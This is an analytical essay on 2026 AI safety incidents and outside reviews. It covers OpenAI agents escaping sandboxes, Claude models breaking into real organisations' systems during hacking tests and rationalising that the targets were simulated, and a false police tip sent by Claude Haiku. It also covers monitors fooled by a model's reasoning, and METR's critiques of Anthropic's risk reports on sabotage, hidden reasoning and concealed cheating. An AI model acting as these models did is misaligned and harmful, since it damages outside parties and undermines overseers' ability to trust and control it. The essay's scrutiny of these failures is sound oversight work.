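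Robinson argues that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", which the company calls iterative deployment. The company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. The Hugging Face breach is one of his examples.

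He blames the culture more than any particular rule. By his account, employees were always rushing and rarely had time to consider major changes. As far as he knew, he had never worked with anyone who had practical experience keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Before anyone builds much stronger systems, he also wants a science for establishing whether a model will behave safely when nobody is watching. He doubts that the companies will make these changes without outside pressure.

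OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. The pauses in training and the new monitoring support that reply, but it does not address Robinson's objection that the improvements come after the failures. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) describes sceptical online comments saying that people who leave AI companies on grounds of conscience should disclose how much equity they hold and have sold. Robinson's financial interests might affect why he spoke when he did, but they have little bearing on whether OpenAI learns mainly from its failures, which the company's own documents describe it doing.

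A better defence of trial and error is that developers have to learn partly by watching their systems fail, because nobody can yet calculate what an AI agent will do the way nuclear engineers can calculate much of what a reactor will do. Hugging Face suffered a serious but limited breach, and OpenAI learned things from it that its planned tests had not revealed. The nuclear industry is also an imperfect model, as the Three Mile Island accident showed.

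But trial and error works only if people learn from the small errors before a large one happens. In May, June and early July, OpenAI had three chances to learn, with relatively little harm done, that its agents would break out of their sandboxes, and it acted on the third as if the problem were faulty software. Someone responsible for collecting every report of such behaviour, with the authority to keep the evaluations stopped, would have helped more than greater caution about releases. The agents escaped during internal testing of a model that OpenAI was never going to release, so that caution would not have prevented the breach.

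Such a person would depend on staff who are willing to pass on bad news. In the same week as Robinson's essay, reports emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch's report of Robinson's resignation did not connect it to the dismissals. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, accepted that safety researchers can't disclose whatever they like, but said it mattered what kind of information the three had mishandled. Until OpenAI explains what kind it was, its remaining staff can't be sure which warnings they may safely share, or with whom.

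## Anthropic's test incidents: a first explanation withdrawn after six weeks

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests and began searching their records for anything similar. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. Willison (2026) called them similar to the OpenAI case, "albeit less impressive". The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

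In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of secret information. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target had shut down.

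### The explanation of 30 July

A week after the search began, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in which it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) Anthropic inferred that the false instruction had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated, because the models regularly described the internet as a simulation in their chains of thought. It also expressed "cautious optimism", partly because the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped attacking once it recognised that its target was real.

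The same document contained evidence against this explanation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then argued itself back into believing it was in a simulation. Anthropic remarked that a human participant would probably have realised, from the lengths the model went to, that this was no longer an exercise. Opus 4.7 had recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real and had continued the attack, so belief in a simulation could not explain four of the six runs. Anthropic explained those four differently, saying that the model took the real company to be part of the exercise.

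In the other two runs, the models wrote that they were in a simulation. This was weak evidence that they had made a reasonable mistake, because a model that was explaining away every sign to the contrary would be about as likely to write the same thing.

News reports repeated the July explanation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed the open connection to the misunderstanding with the testing partner. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) contrasted the two companies, citing Anthropic's account that its models had shown no sign of trying to cheat.

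### The evidence that changed the conclusion

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection could not explain that case. By 31 August, Anthropic no longer attributed the July incidents to operational failures alone. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, but left open whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their targets were real.

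On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its July explanation. It called the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had studied Mythos 5 most closely, using several methods.

Researchers read the transcript more closely and showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised about 1% of the pieces as real, had treated 72% as part of the simulation, and had not addressed whether the rest were real.

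This gap does not prove bias by itself. Nobody had told the fresh copies that they had no internet access, and someone who has been told so by a normally reliable source should discount realistic details somewhat. But that discount should shrink as evidence builds, and Mythos 5's grew. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers soon after committing to its plan, but in near zero by the time it published the package.

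Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note (27% of the time) than in ordinary follow-up questions (13%). When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. Anthropic warns that the wording of a question also changed the answers, which limits how much can be concluded from any one percentage.

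The strongest evidence against the first explanation came from re-running the model from chosen points in the transcript after editing what it had just seen. When researchers added signs of the real internet just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of re-runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead with the attack about 45% of the time, as it had without the added signs. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

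The model's belief did have some influence. Bluntly telling it that the computer was live on the public internet always stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, though in 22% of re-runs it then looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when placed immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when placed three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity can outweigh an instruction. The re-runs also have limits, because they cannot reproduce the original environment perfectly and they start partway through, so the model may just be continuing a harmful course already under way.

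Interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal activity instead of its words, only slightly strengthened the case for biased reasoning. One tool translates that activity into ordinary sentences. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output indicated that they were real. But the tool's output can include fabrications, and Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own.

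The other two models also looked different after six weeks of work:

| Model | Anthropic's account in July | Anthropic's findings in September |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | Stopped once it realised that the target was real | Stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of re-runs from that point |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Knew the target was real but assumed it was part of the exercise | Questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of re-runs |

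The finding about the research model removed much of the basis for the optimism in July, because the model's good behaviour may have been luck. Anthropic points out that a model with a small chance of stopping at each step might still stop eventually, but only if those chances are fairly independent of one another.

Part of the July explanation still held. When researchers added a notice to the real company's system saying that access was forbidden, the share of re-runs in which Opus 4.7 accessed it fell from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all the remaining access was reading. When the research model was given an explicit way to abandon an impossible task without penalty, it always did so within four steps of finding its target gone. Both results suggest that better instructions would have prevented much of the harm. Anthropic also found no sign that any model had goals beyond its assigned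 task or tried to hide what it had done.

Anthropic still says it trusts the models' reasoning and their answers to questions more than the re-runs or the interpretability results, because researchers have the most experience interpreting the first two. That preference is odd after July. Experience helps researchers avoid technical mistakes, but it does not make a model's account of itself accurate. Anthropic uses a better rule elsewhere in the same report, where it has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions. AI graders classified most of the models' outputs, and people could not check them all, but an error in the grader tends to affect both sides of a comparison equally.

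### The search that missed a case

Anthropic's staff had not noticed the attacks when they happened. Earlier in 2026 the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it later admitted that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Staff monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally used automated review on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In July Anthropic acknowledged that a test environment full of fictional companies can seem low-risk because nothing inside it is real.

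The July report described a search of 141,006 runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access". In September Anthropic described these as runs in which it had *believed* Claude could have had access. It had relied on AI agents for the search so that it could disclose the incidents quickly, and the agents had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, which was preparing to investigate.

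It described a fourth incident, from January, about three months before any of the others. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. The model tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. It then broke into a third party's machine, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

Anthropic responded by searching about 481 million transcripts, including those from training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

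Finding all four again is a useful but small check on the search. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from tests by one partner, so the search may be worse at finding incidents that look different.

Relying on an AI reviewer adds the risk that the reasoning of the model under review will mislead it. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. The July report had made much the same mistake. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The large search did find the Mythos 5 case, which suggests that it was harder to mislead. But OpenAI's safeguards since the Hugging Face breach rely heavily on monitors that read a model's chain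 of thought, and they may have the same weakness.

### Why the audits gave no warning

Before releasing a model, Anthropic audits its alignment, partly by having an automated auditor test it in simulated situations. These audits had found milder versions of both faults. Claude Fable 5, for instance, had justified fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. But the audits had not indicated that an incident as severe as the Mythos 5 one was likely.

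Anthropic says it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. A model with the fault could therefore pass every audit. The runs in the incidents also lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic is now extending its audits to cover tasks that are impossible as specified and runs of thousands of steps.

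In a test built around the missing situation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than ordinary use would produce, because the automated auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model took at least part of the situation to be fake, which was correct in this test.

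That complicates the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that models behave better when they think they are being tested. These models behaved worst when they thought nothing was real. A model that attacks whatever it takes to be simulated is dangerous whenever it is mistaken, as Mythos 5 was, so a developer would be wrong to dismiss such results as play-acting.

An earlier decision had probably made the fault worse. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without some early exercises in respecting boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic chose it, and now calls removing the exercises a mistake.

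The choice resembles OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o, when users' preferences also outweighed a faint warning. Anthropic had some reason for it, since weak evidence suggested that the exercises made the model lazy. But failing to find a clear difference between two versions does not show that they are equally safe, especially when the tests omit the situations in which they would differ. A later experiment scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 was the worst. A version trained on a wider range of such exercises averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

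### Real websites and a false police tip

A month after the September report, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on their own web access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and considered them much less severe than the hacking incidents.

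In the best-known case, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, it told Philadelphia police that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description.

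The model sent the tip on 18 July, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had filed the tip as spam and never investigated it, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

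The tip predates Anthropic's July review by five days, but the review covered only hacking tests and so could not have found it. The September search reported no other incidents as severe as the four, but this did not rule out less severe ones. Both statements were accurate within their limits, though a reader could easily have concluded from them that Anthropic had found everything important.

Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". In September it had reported that its new real-time monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the hacking incidents. The two positions are consistent because those monitors look for attempts to escape a test environment. A model that fills in a form on a page it was sent to visit is not escaping, so the monitors' reliability in catching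 escape attempts is little evidence that they would catch this behaviour.

### Judging the six weeks

There is a good case that this was a quick and candid correction. Anthropic searched for incidents that nobody had complained about and published them within a week. It partly withdrew its explanation after 32 days and fully withdrew it after 41. NASA and Thiokol, by comparison, kept finding reasons to accept O-ring damage for more than four years. The correction also went against Anthropic's interests, since the company had to describe one of its production models as unusually misaligned and admit that its own training decision had probably contributed.

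A less generous reader would point out that the July explanation suited the company well. Anthropic offered it in a list of differences between its own incidents and OpenAI's, when OpenAI was under heavy criticism. It later blamed the limits of the July analysis on its wish to disclose quickly. Haste explains the thin analysis, but not the firm conclusion. Anthropic could have published the same facts on the same day and written that it did not yet know why the models had carried on. It also withdrew the explanation in the same report that announced METR's agreement to investigate, with access to transcripts and staff that would soon have shown METR how badly the explanation fitted.

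The timing of the withdrawal does not show whether Anthropic's investigation was honest or reluctant, because either kind would have taken several weeks and finished at about the time METR was due to begin. Anthropic had announced its talks with METR on 30 July, in the same document as the first explanation, so it was expecting outside scrutiny from the start.

The July text is more revealing, because its authors would hardly have quoted Mythos 5's "NOT okay" or reported that Opus 4.7 had recognised a real company if they had known their explanation was false. They probably believed what they wrote, and gave too little weight to evidence they had reported themselves. Motivated reasoning could explain that, but so could habit, because researchers are used to treating a chain of thought as a fair guide to what a model is doing. Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it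 means for a model to hold a belief, but it does not say whether anyone raised that question before 30 July.

Preparing for the outside review exposed the missing transcripts, which improved the evidence before METR had published anything. The day after Anthropic withdrew its firm first explanation, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still repeated it, describing a model that had simply believed the information its environment provided.

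METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents as of early December 2026. Its agreement was for an initial eight weeks, with a possible extension. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was also receiving access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain kinds of information.

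Such removals can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on a different subject, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An incident report may need fewer cuts, because much of the relevant evidence concerns how one model behaved and what staff thought about it. The outside investigators at OpenAI had to leave the company's own response out of their inquiry. Anthropic has said its employees may share confidential information with METR, so METR could ask them when someone first doubted the July explanation and whom that person told.

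## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviewers

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's written safety arguments for about a year before it agreed to investigate the four intrusions. In those reviews, it asked for the evidence behind Anthropic's claims of low risk. METR mostly agreed with Anthropic's risk grades but did not always think Anthropic had justified them.

### The pilot report on sabotage

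Anthropic published the first of these arguments in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when drafting began. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For instance, a model might hide a backdoor in code or poison its successor's training data. The report describes the exercise as practice. Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a document, because Anthropic (2025) had determined that Opus 4 fell short of the relevant capability threshold. The report also avoids the term "safety case", because it estimates the existing risk rather than arguing that the risk meets a standard set in advance. Haddon-Cave had recommended a similar change of name after the Nimrod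 crash.

They judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. Their main reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not dependably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. They did not think these reasons were enough by themselves, so they also examined nine routes to disaster.

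Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, a group of employees who had not written it. Sam Bowman, the report's lead author, writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team had all the information the authors had, checked the facts and independently analysed many of the results. The team disputed some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

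METR also accepted the conclusion but raised more objections. The published version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. An earlier draft listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, many of which Anthropic addressed by revising its report. METR's main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not conceal a complex plan, but recognising a test or keeping quiet about a motive may not be complex. A model could learn in training to do either by habit, without mentioning it in its chain of thought. Reading its reasoning and testing its behaviour would then both reveal less than Anthropic supposed.

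METR found a similar weakness in the evidence about cheating. During training, Opus 4 wrote about cheating less and less, and its cheating in code fell at the same rate. Anthropic took this as a good sign, arguing that a model learning to hide its cheating would have stopped mentioning it faster than it stopped doing it. METR replied that nobody knew what the two rates would look like in a model that was learning to hide. The result fitted Anthropic's claim, but Anthropic had no good estimate of how likely the same result would be if the claim were false.

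The question of hidden reasoning depended partly on how Opus 4 was trained. If training had penalised the model for writing suspicious thoughts, the model might have stopped writing them but still acted on them. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic replied that any such pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

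The error was one of fact, not logic, so an outsider could not have found it by reading the argument more carefully. It was probably an honest mistake, since Anthropic looked for the contrary evidence and handed it over. But if METR had not asked how the authors knew, they might never have checked.

METR still thought the evidence as a whole supported the conclusion, partly because the model's limited abilities made a catastrophe unlikely even if it had a hidden motive. That was reasonable, but it made the pilot an easy test of the review process, because reviewers can accept gaps in an argument about a weak model that would be more serious for a stronger one.

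### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

METR reviewed two arguments about Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model. The first again concerned sabotage. METR accepted the overall grade in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), but was uncertain about one of the four main claims supporting it, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR also learned privately of flaws in an experiment testing whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic said the model was probably worse at this than the company had reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

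The second argument was about automated research. If a model can do AI research without people, its developer might build stronger models faster than anyone can make them safe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company and so could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous fields, such as weapons research, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

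Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability were saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer show their limits. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%.

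Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five had never directly said so. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, and counted the missing answer as a no. The correct result was 15 answers of "unlikely" and one missing.

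Even 15 sincere answers could not support a grade of "very low", because people who put the chance at 1% or at 45% would have ticked the same box. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people write any percentage.

The wording may also have biased people towards reassuring answers. The survey began with a statement that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the crucial question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered these minor problems. It had a further reason to doubt that staff could answer accurately, because programmers in its earlier trial had misjudged how much AI was helping them.

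METR also thought that contacting only the five could have biased the result, since people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. It had seen only summaries of the conversations but had no reason to suspect strong pressure. Even without any pressure, asking people to reconsider only alarming answers would be a problem, because the reassuring answers don't get the same scrutiny. Suppose a third of people change their answer when asked to reconsider. If Anthropic had gone back to all 16, about two of the five would have switched to "unlikely" and about four of the other 11 would have switched away from it, leaving about seven people who did not think it unlikely. Going back only to the five would leave about three.

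One reason to trust the staff is that the programmers METR studied overestimated AI's usefulness, so if Anthropic's researchers share that tendency, their doubts about Opus 4.6 deserve more weight. But METR was most sceptical about people's ability to judge what a model could do at its best, especially when they had spent little time with it. Even researchers who overrate how much a model has helped them may underrate what it could do after three months of software improvements.

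Staff have since given much higher estimates when asked about their own productivity. Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos, had made its employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this very unlikely if it means that AI was worth as much as having every employee work four times as fast. The answers depend heavily on what people think they are estimating. In a survey of AI users by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but raised the *value* of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR warned that even these answers might be too high. A developer that bases a safety claim on such a survey needs to show that its question measures the danger and that a different wording would not have reversed the answer.

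### Right, but not for the reasons given

In May 2026, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 in automated research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this" (METR, 2026). With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

Two things outside the report persuaded METR: its own tests, which suggested that the model could not automate research, and several months of public use, which had produced no credible account of it doing so in any important field. The lack of such accounts is stronger evidence here than it was for sabotage, because many people would have a reason to try a widely available model that could do a researcher's job, and to tell others that it worked. Most of this evidence became available after Anthropic had assigned its grade.

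Anthropic had more evidence than it published. It gave METR examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 made and data on how staff used the model and how fast its models were improving. METR said this evidence meaningfully lowered its estimate of the risk, but was not enough by itself. Anthropic therefore had better grounds for its confidence than it published, but was still more confident than its evidence could support.

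METR also objected to the logic of the argument, because ruling out full automation does not rule out a dangerous acceleration. Research could still speed up enormously if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people chose the direction.

METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey by stating that one respondent had never directly answered and by restoring the word "modest", which Anthropic had left out when describing the software improvements in the question. In an updated review, METR withdrew its criticisms of these two errors but kept its verdict. The corrections made the description accurate without making the survey stronger evidence.

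The weak support for the conclusion matters even if the conclusion was true, because a developer reuses its methods on the next model. Staff could have answered "less than 50%" about a model with a 2% chance of replacing a colleague and about one with a 45% chance, so the survey could have cleared both. If the safer model went through the process first, nobody would have noticed the weakness from the outcome.

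### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second full risk report on 14 August 2026, covering its models as they stood on 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) summarises the changes in the 186-page document. Anthropic raised its risk grades for misalignment and for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It kept automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because its best tests of the relevant tasks had saturated.

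Anthropic built its case on misalignment from eight claims. One is that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour without anyone knowing. If they did have it, Anthropic thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so a great deal depends on the words "very unlikely". Anthropic gave four grounds for them:

- Its experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
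- Its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The training that these particular models received makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The results of its alignment tests make it unlikely.

Four moderate grounds for confidence can add up to a strong one, but only if they can fail separately. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start out even and each ground cuts them to a third. If the four grounds are independent, the probability falls to about 1%. If they all share one weakness and together count for no more than a single ground, it falls only to 25%. Anthropic's grounds partly overlap. Its confidence in earlier models, for instance, came partly from alignment tests similar to those it ran on the newer one. The company lists as a limitation of its case that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which would weaken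 both grounds.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the text. Such a review can find gaps in the reasoning, but it is unlikely to find a mistake like the one about training pressure in 2025, which was discovered because METR asked for information that was not in the report.

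A clearer example is the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, which were off for contractors for eleven months. METR was reviewing other parts of the February report during the last weeks of the gap, but not the chemical and biological sections. If it had read them, it would have found a sensible argument that treated the filters as working. Finding the gap required testing the filters, for example by sending a harmless prompt that should trigger them from every platform where people use the model.

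### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In November METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the August report's argument about automated research. METR had far more information this time, because its team had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

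These judgements are compatible because a company sets an early warning threshold below the level at which it expects serious danger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives Anthropic's definition of its threshold for automating AI research. The company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and when automation plausibly explains the speedup. Anthropic's policy can require outside review once a model has crossed this threshold.

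According to the public version of Anthropic's August report, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this sentence with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

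The published sentence was accurate as a best guess, but it left out the uncertainty. METR's later estimate from benchmark scores, which gives an idea of the size of that uncertainty, put the acceleration at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Reading that interval as a spread of plausible values gives roughly a two-in-five chance that the true figure is above 2. Nobody could say with much confidence which side of the threshold the company was on.

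This differs from the 2026 survey, where Anthropic seems to have believed more than its evidence could show. Here the authors recognised the uncertainty, but the public text was firmer than their private view. The wording may have changed because Anthropic was removing confidential figures. Anthropic did disclose the overall trend, saying in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in this study, thinks the company has already met it.

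According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. AP (2026) also reported this figure. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

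The benchmark estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and METR gets only 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster. METR also based its conclusion on other evidence, but most of that evidence is confidential.

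The finding that research at Anthropic was running at about double its old speed supports METR's objection from May. The speedup did not require full automation, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

Reviewers can also be too sure of their expectations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised that so many experts, including people at METR, had not expected a large acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR used its access to internal data to correct this expectation, which would have been hard for outsiders working from public models.

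### The same gap at other companies

Anthropic is the easiest developer to criticise in this way because it has published more of its reasoning and invited reviews of it. Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) examined the reports on dangerous abilities that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published with their models. It found that the companies usually did not explain why their results, many of which looked alarming, showed that a model was safe.

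OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on most of the biology tests OpenAI reported, yet the company judged it just short of being able to meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI did not explain how it had set that threshold or what score would have changed its judgment. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as safe enough for weaker protection, but did not make clear how the test results supported this distinction.

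Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies were not drawing out their models' full abilities in testing. A model that scored low may therefore have been capable of more than the testers saw.

A company could have good reasons for its safety claims that it does not publish. METR dropped or downgraded several objections to Anthropic's sabotage argument after private correspondence, so someone who reads only the public text will sometimes judge the argument too harshly. Stein-Perlman's criticism covers only what the companies had shown, not what their staff knew, and the models he discussed are long out of date. But he found the same missing step at three companies, so the weakness METR found in Anthropic's staff survey was probably not unique to one company or one set of authors.

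Bot Mutiny reports that two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally, and found vulnerabilities in the monitoring system as it existed up to 21 July 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

### Access, redactions and the veto

METR's reviews differed greatly in how much METR could see and in how much control Anthropic kept over the published text:

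| METR's review | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text | How Anthropic used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, October 2025 | Unredacted report, written answers, one structured staff interview | Review before publication | Made no changes |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Report, private supplement, written answers | Redaction and veto | Used neither |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal version of the report | Redaction and veto | Used neither, but its feedback led to minor edits |
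| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data, private report, about 15 interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Removed most of the key evidence |

An unused veto can still influence a review, because reviewers know about it while they write. METR was willing to publish an unfavourable verdict in May, which suggests that the effect was not large. METR said at the time that it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto, and the November study met that condition.

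The November study also shows a drawback of better access. Most of what a reviewer learns inside a company is confidential, so the best-informed review was also the hardest for readers to check. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and arguably about safety as well. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on its word. In 2025, by contrast, METR had found Anthropic's redactions small and on balance justified.

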